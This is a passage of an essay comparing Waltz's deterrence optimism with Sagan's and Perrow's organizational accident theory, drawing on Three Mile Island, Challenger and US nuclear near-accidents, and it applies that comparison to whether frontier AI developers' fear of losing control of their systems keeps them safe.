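# Nuclear Accident Theory versus Deterrence Optimism as a Guide to the Safety of AI Developers

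## What did Waltz claim about nuclear weapons, and what did Sagan dispute?

The Waltz–Sagan debate is an exchange between two American political scientists, Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, about what happens when more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Waltz expected the new owners to handle them carefully because anyone can see how disastrous failure would be. Sagan expected dangerous failures anyway, because the weapons are in the hands of large organizations, which do not reliably do what their leaders intend. The broader question of whether fear of disaster makes the holders of dangerous technology safe has come up again with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Here the disaster is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. A developer would suffer from loss of control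 along with everyone else, so it has a motive to prevent it, but Waltz and Sagan disagreed about how much safety such a motive provides.

### The exchange in print

Waltz opened the debate with *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), a short monograph that the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London published as Adelphi Paper 171. He argued against the belief, which he admitted most people held, that each additional nuclear state makes the world more dangerous. Seven states, counting India and Israel, had acquired the weapons in 35 years. Waltz thought the number would someday reach ten, twelve or eighteen, and he preferred a slow increase to either a rapid one or none at all. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), he also attacked the beliefs that deterrence is hard to maintain and that its breakdown would mean Armageddon.

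Sagan came to the subject through the practical handling of nuclear weapons. Sagan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists him as a staff officer in 1984–85 in the nuclear and chemical division of the organization that serves the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to Princeton University Press's page for his 1993 book, *The Limits of Safety*, his research in formerly classified archives uncovered a hidden history of close calls with American weapons. In the spring of 1994 he applied the same approach to Waltz's thesis in "The Perils of Proliferation", an article in *International Security*. Waltz's critics had until then mostly argued that deterrence might fail in particular regions. Sagan wanted a rival theory, and he took it from the study of organizations.

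Waltz and Sagan then published their essays, with a reply from each to the other, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), which became a standard text in international relations courses. The second edition, *A Debate Renewed*, added India and Pakistan, terrorism and missile defence. Sagan dates it to 2002, though it is often cited as 2003. W. W. Norton published the third edition, *An Enduring Debate*, in November 2012, with new material on Iraq, Iran, North Korea and proposals to abolish nuclear weapons.

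Both men had allies. Sagan's chapter of the joint book, *More Will Be Worse*, lists several scholars who shared Waltz's view for at least some countries. John Mearsheimer, for example, thought the world would be safer if Germany, Ukraine and Japan had nuclear weapons. The two camps became known as proliferation optimists and proliferation pessimists, the names given in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002). More broadly, a deterrence optimist is someone who expects the fear of catastrophe to make those who hold any dangerous technology careful with it.

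### Why the fear of retaliation should keep the peace

Waltz's argument starts from the fact that no authority stands above states. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, a chapter in a 1989 volume on major wars, he calls this condition anarchy and defines it as the absence of a central monopoly of legitimate force. For the purposes of theory, he treats states as "unitary actors wanting at least to survive". This unitary actor assumption treats a state or company as one decision-maker with one set of aims. With no one to protect it, each state must look after its own security, which Waltz called self-help. The arms it buys for that purpose alarm its neighbours, who buy arms in turn. Under these conditions, the chance of war depends heavily on how easily states can make themselves secure, which depends partly on their weapons.

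In the monograph, Waltz distinguishes two ways to dissuade an attacker that people often confuse. A state can build a defence so strong that the attack would fail, as France meant to do with the Maginot Line, or it can threaten punishment so severe that even a successful attack would not be worth making. Waltz calls only the second deterrence, and a purely deterrent force provides no defence. Nuclear weapons suit deterrence unusually well because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Waltz thought small warheads might also serve for defence on the battlefield, but his case rests mainly on punishment.

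Rational deterrence theory is the view that states avoid attacking nuclear-armed rivals because the damage from retaliation would outweigh any gain. The theory predates Waltz's monograph, and Knopf names Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as its most influential founding work. Waltz extended it to every state that might acquire the bomb, including poor and unstable ones.

Waltz argued that governments take more care the more harm they expect from a war. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia and blundered into the Crimean War with scant information and vague plans. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev were extremely cautious. Conventional war leaves room for wishful thinking. Germany and France both hoped to win in 1914 although they believed their forces were about equal, and Japan in 1941 gambled on a series of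 events that was possible but not very likely. Any defeat would also be distant and limited. Between nuclear states, Waltz argued, leaders worry about whether they will survive rather than whether they will win. They don't need precise estimates of the opposing forces to judge that danger, because a few warheads can destroy a few cities.

Waltz also argued that deterrence by retaliation removes some of the reasons for fighting. A state that relies on conventional defence wants more territory to give it time to respond to an attack, but one that relies on retaliation doesn't need the extra land. It also has no reason to match its rival missile for missile once it can inflict damage the rival will not accept, so an arms race becomes pointless. He expected new nuclear states, most of which were short of money, to understand this sooner than the superpowers had.

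A small chance of retaliation is enough, on this account, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a conquest would bring the attacker a gain G, while retaliation would cost it L and cancel the gain. If the victim retaliates with probability p, the attack pays on average only when

(1 − p)G > pL, which is the same as p < G / (G + L).

If the loss from retaliation is 999 times the gain from attacking, an attacker loses on average whenever the chance of retaliation is above one in a thousand. Waltz offered no such formula and distrusted such calculations. He quoted the political scientist Patrick Morgan, who said that anyone who tries to compute the cost of a nuclear war has missed the point. Waltz thought states hold back because they cannot know how much damage they would suffer. American planners under Robert McNamara had once defined the damage needed to deter the Soviet Union as a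 fifth to a fourth of its population and half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz called such estimates absurdly high.

This view also let Waltz set aside an old puzzle about deterrence. Once an attack has come, retaliation gains the victim nothing and may bring more warheads down on it, so an aggressor might bet that the victim will not retaliate. Waltz answered that the aggressor's uncertainty matters, rather than the victim's incentives, because no government can bet its existence on another government's cool reasoning. He drew on the strategist Bernard Brodie, who had asked how governments in fact behave in the presence of awesome dangers and had answered "very carefully".

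*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the second edition in The National Interest, raised a problem unrelated to organizations. Waltz assumes that one state might attack and another wants to be left alone, but in many crises, such as that of 1914, it is hard to tell attacker from defender. When both sides have nuclear weapons and both believe that fear will make the other give way, each has a reason to press harder, and the advantage goes to the side more willing to take risks. Waltz had partly answered this in 1981, when he argued that a country ordinarily cares more about keeping its own territory than an attacker cares about taking it, and that both sides know this. But he conceded that this argument holds only where ownership is clear. He did not think Israel's nuclear weapons would deter attacks on the lands it occupied, and he allowed that a threat from outside does little where a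 regime's main enemies are internal. His theory is therefore strongest for invasions of a nuclear state's undisputed territory and much weaker for the disputes that usually lead to crises.

In 1981, Waltz attributed the post-war peace to both nuclear weapons and the division of the world between two superpowers, which made it clear who threatened whom. He expected this division to last because he thought no third state could match the United States and the Soviet Union, and middle-sized powers could not usefully pool their nuclear forces. His Cold War evidence therefore comes from a period when both causes were at work, and it cannot show by itself how much each contributed.

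### Why new nuclear states should behave like old ones

Many of Waltz's critics accepted that deterrence had worked between Washington and Moscow but doubted that it would work elsewhere. Some feared that rulers in other countries would not be rational. Waltz replied that a ruler needs very little reasoning ability to be deterred. Idi Amin of Uganda slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, yet he quickly stopped goading Britain when it seemed that British troops might come. Muammar Qaddafi's Libya and Anwar Sadat's Egypt exchanged commando raids and air strikes in July 1977, but both kept the fighting limited. Following the Israeli scholar Shai Feldman, Waltz described such rulers as "sensitive to costs". He thought this was enough for deterrence, since even a leader who cannot weigh probabilities can want to have a country left to rule. Nuclear peace, he argued, depends on rulers' "aversion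 to running catastrophic risks", whether or not they are rational in any fuller sense.

Hitler is the hard case for Waltz's argument. Waltz thought that from 1936 to 1939 Hitler calculated realistically and would have held back from anything that threatened Germany with immediate mass death. By 1945, Hitler might well have fired any nuclear weapons he had. Waltz gave two reasons to doubt this. First, a ruler facing certain defeat loses authority, and when Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945, no one responded. Second, no enemy would push a nuclear state to total defeat. Both points are plausible, but the first is odd coming from Waltz because it depends on subordinates disobeying, and everywhere else he treats the state as a single actor whose decisions are carried out.

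Waltz made several arguments about unstable governments, of uneven strength. He argued that the shakiest governments are the least likely to start a nuclear programme, because it takes many years and a good deal of administrative skill, and that soldiers who want to seize or keep power have more use for troops than for warheads. If a nuclear state did fall into turmoil, he could not see whom the factions would target or what they would gain. He granted that one side in a civil war might fire a warhead at the other's stronghold, but called that a national tragedy, not an international one. Weak civilian control of the military did not worry him much because, he wrote, generals dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like.

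Other critics worried about nuclear weapons in the hands of hostile neighbours with a common border, or of revolutionary regimes. Waltz answered that the Soviet Union and China were bitter enemies with a long frontier, and the bomb had made them deal with each other cautiously. He also argued that states that are radical at home seldom stay radical abroad, because other states punish them for it. He expected weak nuclear states to be even more careful than strong ones because they have less room for error, and he suspected some Western writers of imperial condescension towards the people of poorer countries. In 2010, he wrote in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that every new nuclear nation had behaved exactly like the old ones.

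Waltz saw small arsenals as an advantage because warheads are fairly light and a government can hide and move them. A poor state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals guess at a larger number. His example of a weak force that deters a strong one was China. In 1979 a pseudonymous analyst had estimated that China had 60 to 80 medium-range missiles, a similar number of intermediate-range missiles and 80 obsolete bombers. The analyst judged that many of them were unreliable and that the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Waltz wrote that "virtually all" is not good enough for a Soviet leader, because nothing Moscow could win from China was worth losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk.

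Waltz gives accidents only a few sentences in this long discussion. He reasoned that any state able to build or maintain nuclear weapons must have trained scientists and engineers, and that it would use them to keep the weapons safe. "They have every incentive to do so", he wrote, because no state would want to suffer retaliation after one of its warheads accidentally struck another country. He also argued from experience that every nuclear country had gone through a period when its forces were crude and its relations with rivals were at their worst, yet had kept control of its weapons. The public record in 1981 gave him fair grounds for this claim, but Sagan's archival work later put that record in question.

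Waltz wrote in the monograph that no one could say nuclear weapons would never be used, and that if minor powers did use them "the world will not end". But he grew more confident over time. In 1981 he argued that nuclear weapons made war between their owners less likely. In later writings that Sagan quotes, he said the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". The National Interest noted that in the second edition of the joint book, Waltz also said nuclear weapons cancel out superiority in conventional forces.

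### Three requirements and one motive

To test this optimism Sagan needed something more definite than a general expectation of caution. He listed three conditions that have to hold if deterrence between two nuclear states is to be stable:

- The state that gets the bomb first must not launch a preventive war while its rival is still building one.
- Both states must have second-strike forces, meaning forces of which enough would survive a surprise attack to retaliate with unacceptable damage.
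- The arsenals must not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

Knopf reports that optimists and pessimists alike accept these conditions as the main tests. They overlap with a list Waltz drew up in 1981 but don't quite match it. Waltz asked that part of the force should appear able to survive an attack, that its survival should not depend on firing early in response to what might be a false alarm, and that the weapons should be safe from accident and misuse. He treated preventive war separately, while Sagan put it first on his list. Sagan's second condition covers false alarms, because a state whose missiles can survive an attack has no need to launch them on a warning.

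Waltz derived the first condition from an attacker's self-interest at two stages of a rival's nuclear programme. Early on, when the rival clearly has no bomb, an attack carries no risk of a nuclear reply. But unless it destroys the rival's entire capacity to start again, the attacker must be ready to strike again or occupy the country, and either would be a heavy burden. Later, the attacker cannot be certain that the rival has no bomb. An untested weapon may work, as the one dropped on Hiroshima did, and Egypt could not know whether Israel had no warheads, ten or twenty. Governments had still considered such attacks. Truman's navy secretary, Francis Matthews, made a speech that seemed to favour one, Nasser of Egypt threatened one in 1960, and both superpowers considered striking China.

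In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear facility. Waltz used the strike to show how little such attacks achieve, arguing that it strengthened Arab determination to build a bomb and brought Iraq support for its efforts to do so. He may have been right about the results. But by his reasoning, Israel had acted against its own longer-term interest, which counts against using a government's longer-term interest to predict its behaviour.

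Waltz argued that every nuclear state can have a second-strike force, because no state wants weapons that an enemy could destroy in one blow, and nuclear weapons are easy to hide. An attacker has a much harder task, because it must be certain how many warheads the victim has, where each one is, and that none will move or fire before the strike lands. Waltz recalled that in 1962 the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. He added that people who believe terrorists could hide a stolen bomb should also believe that a state can hide its own.

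The argument for the third condition is that states will prevent accidents because an accident could bring retaliation. The arguments for all three conditions thus rely on the same motive, fear of a nuclear strike on one's own country. Knopf, who counted eight passages in the 1981 monograph on the consequences of such a strike, divides the optimists' case into two assertions. The first is that the consequences are so severe and so obvious that any leader will try hard to avoid them. The second is that the three conditions are easy to meet. The second assertion matters as much as the first, since a strong wish to avoid accidents would be little comfort if avoiding them were very hard.

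### Is an interest in safety enough?

Sagan accepted much of this. He did not say that leaders of new nuclear states are mad or that they fail to see how destructive a nuclear war would be. He explicitly distinguished his argument from the psychological criticism of deterrence, which says that some leaders lack the intelligence or emotional stability to make it work. The National Interest complained that he had conceded too much, because his view apparently implied that a world of nuclear states with well-guarded, invulnerable and accident-proof weapons would be a good one.

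Sagan disputed the optimists' belief that new nuclear powers will meet the three conditions because it is in their "obvious interests to do so", calling it "a very problematic belief". He argued that leaders may intend to act rationally, but military organizations with their own routines and interests shape what leaders believe, which options reach them and how their orders are carried out. Knopf similarly describes the pessimists' position as being that nobody will set out to fight a nuclear war, but that what happens can still differ from what a government intends.

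Waltz's general theory offers little help here, by his own account. In the 1989 chapter he says that a theory of international politics deals with regularities and "cannot explain the accidental". He adds that it needs no theory of how each state makes its foreign policy, just as a theory of markets needs no theory of the firm. That is a defensible way to explain why wars recur, or why very different rivals end up behaving alike. But whether a particular air force stores its warheads safely depends on what happens inside a state, which the theory leaves out.

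The three conditions also differ in how directly fear can affect them. A frightened government can decide against a preventive war. Survivable forces take more work, since someone has to design, hide and protect them over many years. Nobody decides to have an accident, so fear of retaliation can make one less likely only by leading people to take precautions. Those people are technicians, guards, pilots and their commanders, most of whom will never speak to the head of government whose fear of war is supposed to keep the weapons safe.

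## Why did organization theorists expect accidents?

The people who handle nuclear warheads follow procedures that others wrote. Organization theory is the study of how routines, limited attention and internal conflicts shape what large organizations do. Sagan used it to explain how an organization can have an accident even when its many capable people all dread one.

### Limited attention and divided interests

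Part of Sagan's explanation rests on bounded rationality, an idea that the American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced and James March helped develop. People in organizations try to act rationally, but they lack the information, time and mental capacity to compare every option. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan describes how organizations cope. They write standard procedures so that many units can work together, and members then follow the procedure instead of thinking each case through. They often "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough. They look for information where training and past experience point them, and may miss a danger that lies elsewhere. They are also prone to goal displacement, in which a measured target replaces the real aim. If headquarters grades a missile unit on inspection scores, for example, the unit may get better at passing inspections than at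 keeping its missiles safe.

Routines can defeat an order from the top without anyone disobeying it. In 1962 the Kremlin badly wanted to keep its missiles in Cuba secret, but the construction crews laid out the sites in the patterns they used at home, and American photo analysts recognized them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), describes a similar effect of the division of labour. Each employee may act legitimately while their combined actions break a rule, and no one is in a position to notice.

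Sagan also drew on research that treats organizations as political. Their units compete for money, size and independence, and their members have careers to protect. A weapons crew and its commanders want different things, and so do an air force and the general staff. Sales and production departments have similar quarrels in most firms. Sagan gives the example of a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania who in 1992 reported a virus in the computer that ran the safety systems. Investigators concluded that he had planted it himself to earn a bonus for improving safety.

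### Complexity and coupling

For accidents, Sagan relied on the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who had written a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) turned the lessons of that accident into a general theory. A normal accident, or system accident, arises from unforeseen interactions in a complex, tightly coupled system. Perrow explains in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, that such accidents are "normal" because the possibility of them is built into the system, even if they rarely happen.

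Perrow's theory rests on two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is interactively complex, because trouble in one place can surface somewhere apparently unrelated. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls linear, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A system is tightly coupled if one failure quickly causes the next, leaving people little room to step in. Its steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, and the only substitutes are the ones its designers provided.

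Perrow placed industries on a grid according to these two properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Universities produce many surprises, but a dean can reverse a bad decision and a colleague can cover for an absent teacher. A dam may fail disastrously, but engineers can understand why. Perrow calls this a component failure accident. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine in a way that baffles the operators and spread before anyone works out what is happening.

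Such systems are also hard to manage. Tight coupling favours central control, because someone who can see the whole system has to respond at once. But complexity is a reason to leave decisions to the people on the spot, since only they are likely to make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organization could do both, and found no clear remedy short of expensive redesign.

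Perrow argued that adding backups, the obvious precaution, can make a system less safe. In a common-mode failure, one cause disables several safeguards at once. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails once in a hundred emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in ten thousand. But if a single cause, such as a power cut, also disables both once in a thousand emergencies, the combined failure rate rises to about eleven in ten thousand. A third safeguard that depends on the same power supply would barely reduce that rate.

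A safeguard can itself cause an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. People may also take more risks when they believe a backup will protect them.

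### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the core, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A core stays hot after shutdown and still needs cooling. Backup pumps should have replaced the lost water, but workers had closed two valves in their lines for a routine test and forgotten to reopen them. *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued eight days later, lists these blocked backup lines first among six human, design and mechanical failures.

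Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that it had closed. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) explains that the light showed only whether the control system had sent the valve a signal, not the valve's actual position. The plant's owners had added the light as an economical fix after the valve had failed once before. Operators could also check the temperature of the valve's drain pipe, but the valve had leaked for weeks, which made those readings unreliable.

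The operators then cut back the water that emergency pumps were forcing into the reactor, and this decision caused most of the damage. No instrument showed the water level around the core, so they judged it from the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. That level was rising even as the reactor lost water, and their training had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely. The core was soon partly uncovered, and more than half of it melted.

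The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account published by a local citizens' group. About 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the reactor's supply, escaped in the first 100 minutes. The accident would have been a minor nuisance if the valve had closed, if the operators had seen that it was open, or if they had left the emergency pumps running. A newcomer to the control room recognized the problem about two hours in. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

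The accident at Three Mile Island may have been foreseeable. Hopkins (2001) asks in his title, *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, and some of Perrow's own evidence suggests that it was not. The same type of valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants. In September 1977 it stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. The memo moved between departments for months until a manager, stopped at the water cooler, said something like "it's okay, no problem". The company sent the warning only after Three Mile Island.

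Perrow replied that the memo looks important only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and no one had a workable way to analyse them. He added that the new instructions to keep the emergency water running proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the company largely reversed them. This is a fair answer about the memo but a less convincing one about the indicator light. The owners already knew that this valve could stick, and they could have installed a gauge showing its true position without foreseeing any strange interactions.

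### Blame and the failure to learn

The presidential commission spread the blame widely but named the operators' actions as the major cause. Consultants to the NRC disagreed and attributed the operators' errors to poor equipment design, procedures and training. Perrow noticed a bias against operators: nobody hears about it when they break a rule and it works, but if an accident follows, investigators record an error and don't review the rule.

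Sagan made such conflicts central to the theory. In *More Will Be Worse* he points out that senior people have good reason to blame junior ones, since it clears their names and firing an operator costs less than rebuilding a system. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about mistakes that did no visible harm, and the organization loses the chance to learn from them. Interests also distort the choice of safeguards. After an accident an organization must appear to be doing something, and a new backup system may bring some unit more staff and money whether or not it makes anyone safer.

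High-reliability theorists hold that some organizations run hazardous technology with very few accidents because of identifiable practices, and they put much of their faith in a strong safety culture. Sagan feared that strong loyalty to the organization could also make members protect its reputation, dismiss critics and cover up failures.

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that bringing in interests and power replaces Perrow's theory instead of extending it. He has a point. Fear of blame would discourage honest reporting in a loosely coupled factory as much as in a missile base, so evidence of it does not support Perrow's claims about complexity. But even if Sagan is wrong about complexity, fear of blame is still a good reason to doubt that armed forces learn from their mistakes.

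### Sagan's predictions about nuclear states

Sagan applied these ideas to each of the three requirements for stable deterrence. He looked first at the United States because its armed forces were highly professional and under firm civilian control. He reasoned that if the problems appeared there, they would probably be worse elsewhere.

On preventive war, he expected officers to favour an attack on a rival's nuclear programme more than civilians would, for five reasons:

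- The people who become officers, and the training they receive, incline them to see war as inevitable in the long run, and therefore as better fought now than later.
- They learn to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces, and give less weight to the diplomatic, moral and domestic costs.
- They prefer offensive plans, which let them act on their own terms, and decisive operations.
- They plan step by step, and so concentrate on the coming war and neglect its aftermath.
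- They regard the post-war world as the politicians' job.

The American record broadly fits organization theory. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the country was on "a suicidal path" if it let the Soviet Union build forces able to destroy it. In June 1954 President Eisenhower, himself a former general, asked a group of officers the question their planning left out: "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" He pictured a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without government or communications.

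Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war, and Sagan does not claim that the United States came close to launching one. Officers were not always more warlike than civilians either. In November 1950, military and civilian advisers alike opposed using the atomic bomb in Korea. Sagan's evidence shows that officers and civilians held different opinions, which becomes dangerous where officers make the final decision. He cites Pakistan, whose military-led government attacked India in 1965 before an expected Indian build-up. Neither country had nuclear weapons then, so the case supports his view of officers but is little evidence of whether fear of a nuclear reply would have restrained them.

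Sagan's second prediction was that armed forces left to themselves might not build arsenals that could survive a surprise attack. Concrete shelters compete for money with the missiles and aircraft that officers value more. New ways of basing weapons often require new missions, which established branches resist. A force that plans to strike first sees little need to survive a strike. Military routines may also reveal where weapons are hidden, and armed forces are unlikely to look for weaknesses until an enemy has exploited them.

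In the mid-1950s the US Strategic Air Command's plan for a crisis was to send its bombers to overseas bases where a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed them. Air force rules required these bases to be crowded, to save money on pipes and roads. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out the danger, but the command resisted until they bypassed it and briefed senior air force leaders. The navy's leadership did not want the missile submarines that later became the safest part of the American arsenal. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no dependable second-strike force until the early 1980s. In these cases survivable forces arrived late and under outside pressure, but the cases don't show that the delay was fatal. No one attacked China's arsenal in those years, as Waltz would have expected of enemies who could not be sure of finding every missile.

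The third prediction concerned accidents. A large arsenal is complex by necessity, and its designers couple it tightly on purpose so that it can retaliate promptly under attack. Sagan thought new nuclear states would run even greater risks than the superpowers had:

- Their weapons would be cruder. UN inspectors who examined an Iraqi bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War found it so unstable that one thought a rifle bullet could set it off.
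- Secret programmes escape outside scrutiny, and their engineers cannot run the full-scale tests that help them develop safe designs.
- Neighbours have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real, while the superpowers at first had hours.
- Leaders who fear a strike on the capital may let local commanders decide when to fire, as Saddam Hussein did with chemical and biological weapons in 1990–91.
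- Civil unrest could bring fighting, sabotage or hasty transport to the places where the weapons are.

He made one important qualification. Most of these dangers would stay dormant until a state deployed fully assembled weapons.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The soldiers and managers in Sagan's account often know what they are hiding or whom they are blaming. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by contrast, traces a disaster to an honest mistake. The US space shuttle's solid rocket boosters had rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from leaking through their joints. Engineers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, found that flights were eroding the rings. They recorded the damage openly and, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'*, added heat-resistant putty as a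 further sealant. With the shuttle returning each time and a second ring in each joint as a backup, NASA came to treat the erosion as an acceptable risk.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching *Challenger* the next morning, because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail. They did not have enough data to prove it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how schedule pressure had by then reversed the burden of proof, so that those who wanted to wait had to show that a launch was unsafe. When *Challenger* launched, the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

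Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of a warning sign, because nothing bad has yet followed, the normalization of deviance. In *System Effects*, she adds that the shuttle was an experimental craft with anomalies on every mission, so worn seals did not stand out. Falling foam, which destroyed *Columbia* in 2003, did not stand out either. NASA's confidence also rested on very little evidence. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. Even if every launch had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, there would have been about a 38 per cent chance that the first 24 all succeeded.

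Vaughan contrasts her account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the likely penalty. Ford's executives seem to have done something like this when they compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with the price they put on expected deaths. A heavier penalty might have changed that decision, but it would have done little at NASA, where the managers believed the launch was safe. This is a serious difficulty for deterrence optimists, who rely on fear of the outcome, because people who have stopped seeing a danger no longer fear it.

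Allinson's *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, accuses her of making the disaster look like business as usual, and therefore inevitable. The teleconference partly supports this objection, because several engineers saw the danger and told the people who could have stopped the launch. Normalization explains why the warning sounded weak to the managers, but it doesn't show that they had to ignore it.

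### Can the prediction of inevitable accidents be wrong?

Vaughan's book classifies *Challenger* as a normal accident. Perrow says it was not one, because designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes, and he says the same of the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl. It is hard to say what would count against the theory if its founder and one of its best-known users disagree about which accidents it covers.

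The word "inevitable" causes a further problem. If a system has the same probability p of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which approaches certainty as n grows, for any p above zero. With p at one in 50, the chance over 50 years is about 64 per cent. With p at one in 10,000, it is about half of one per cent. An accident is inevitable in both cases, but only the first should worry anyone now alive. Nor does the risk have to stay constant. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every year, the chance of an accident stays below 2 per cent for all time. Perrow accepts that risks can fall, and says that most systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become less so.

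In 1981 Perrow made numerical predictions. He counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near-accidents in the short history of American nuclear power, expected about sixteen more within five years, and gave the industry "another five or ten years of grace" before its capacity for catastrophe became evident. The count is hard to check because it depends heavily on what qualifies as a near-accident. The warning of catastrophe has not come true for American commercial plants, where Three Mile Island is still the worst accident, according to the NRC. The agency credits changes in equipment, operator training and inspection, the kinds of improvement Perrow thought could not prevent normal accidents. Chernobyl fell within his ten years, but by his own classification it was not a normal accident.

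He later explained that catastrophes are so rare because several conditions must coincide. In 1984, a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the wind, the nearby housing and the lack of warning all made it deadlier. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential, but none met all those conditions. The explanation is plausible, but it lets a believer in the theory count any disaster as evidence for it and dismiss the absence of disasters as luck.

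Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, tried to test the theory by comparing industries. They argue that if Perrow were right, the industries he calls complex and tightly coupled should have the most accidents, yet commercial aircraft have remarkably few, while mining and oil refining have many. Only the aircraft are a strong counterexample, because Perrow's theory allows for frequent component failures in mining, and he himself put chemical plants among the risky systems. More damagingly, they quote a footnote from his book in which he admits that he may have judged some industries' complexity and coupling partly from how often they had accidents. To the extent that he did, his grid cannot predict accident rates, because he used them to draw it.

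Dulac and colleagues also reject the claim that complexity makes accidents inevitable. They say that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, when engineers can also replace a hazardous material, separate parts that need not interact, or limit the harm from accidents they failed to foresee. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without knowing every way the ship might sink. Perrow himself recommended redesigning some systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled, so the disagreement is mostly about how often organizations will pay for such redesigns.

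A narrower version of the theory is falsifiable. Researchers could rate the complexity and coupling of individual plants with similar hazards, without looking at their accident records, then check whether the ratings predict accidents. Perrow cites a study of chemical plants by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured both properties and supported his theory. Nuclear arsenals are poorly suited to such a test because few states have them and those states keep much of their accident history secret.

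## How close did nuclear organizations come to disaster?

Sagan avoided some of this secrecy by studying the United States, where he could obtain declassified records of how the armed forces handled their weapons day to day. He looked for near-accidents, events that could have led to catastrophe if one or more other things had gone wrong. Such events leave paperwork, and he compared commanders' letters, messages and unit histories with what officials had said at the time. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, included four documents he donated in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), its collection on American false alarms.

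In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan calls the United States, with its professional forces, a "tough test" of his theory. But the American arsenal was also large and ready to fire at short notice, so Perrow would have predicted more trouble with it than with a small arsenal kept in storage. American near-accidents are therefore good evidence that professional forces have near-accidents, but weaker evidence about states with small arsenals.

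### Three incidents in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force had ten silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, from which it fired test missiles across the Pacific to Kwajalein Atoll. When the alert began, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten missiles and aimed them at communist countries. On 26 October, officers at the base launched the tenth on its scheduled test flight without consulting Washington again, as Sagan (2001) recounts in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*. Nobody had considered that the Soviet Union might know about the warheads and mistake the launch for the start of an attack.

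A peacetime routine had continued through the crisis, and no American procedure stopped it. The risk of war from this one launch was probably very small. The Soviet Union had no satellites in 1962 that could detect a launch, so it would have needed a ship or an agent nearby to raise the alarm within minutes. But the officers at Vandenberg had not thought about the risk.

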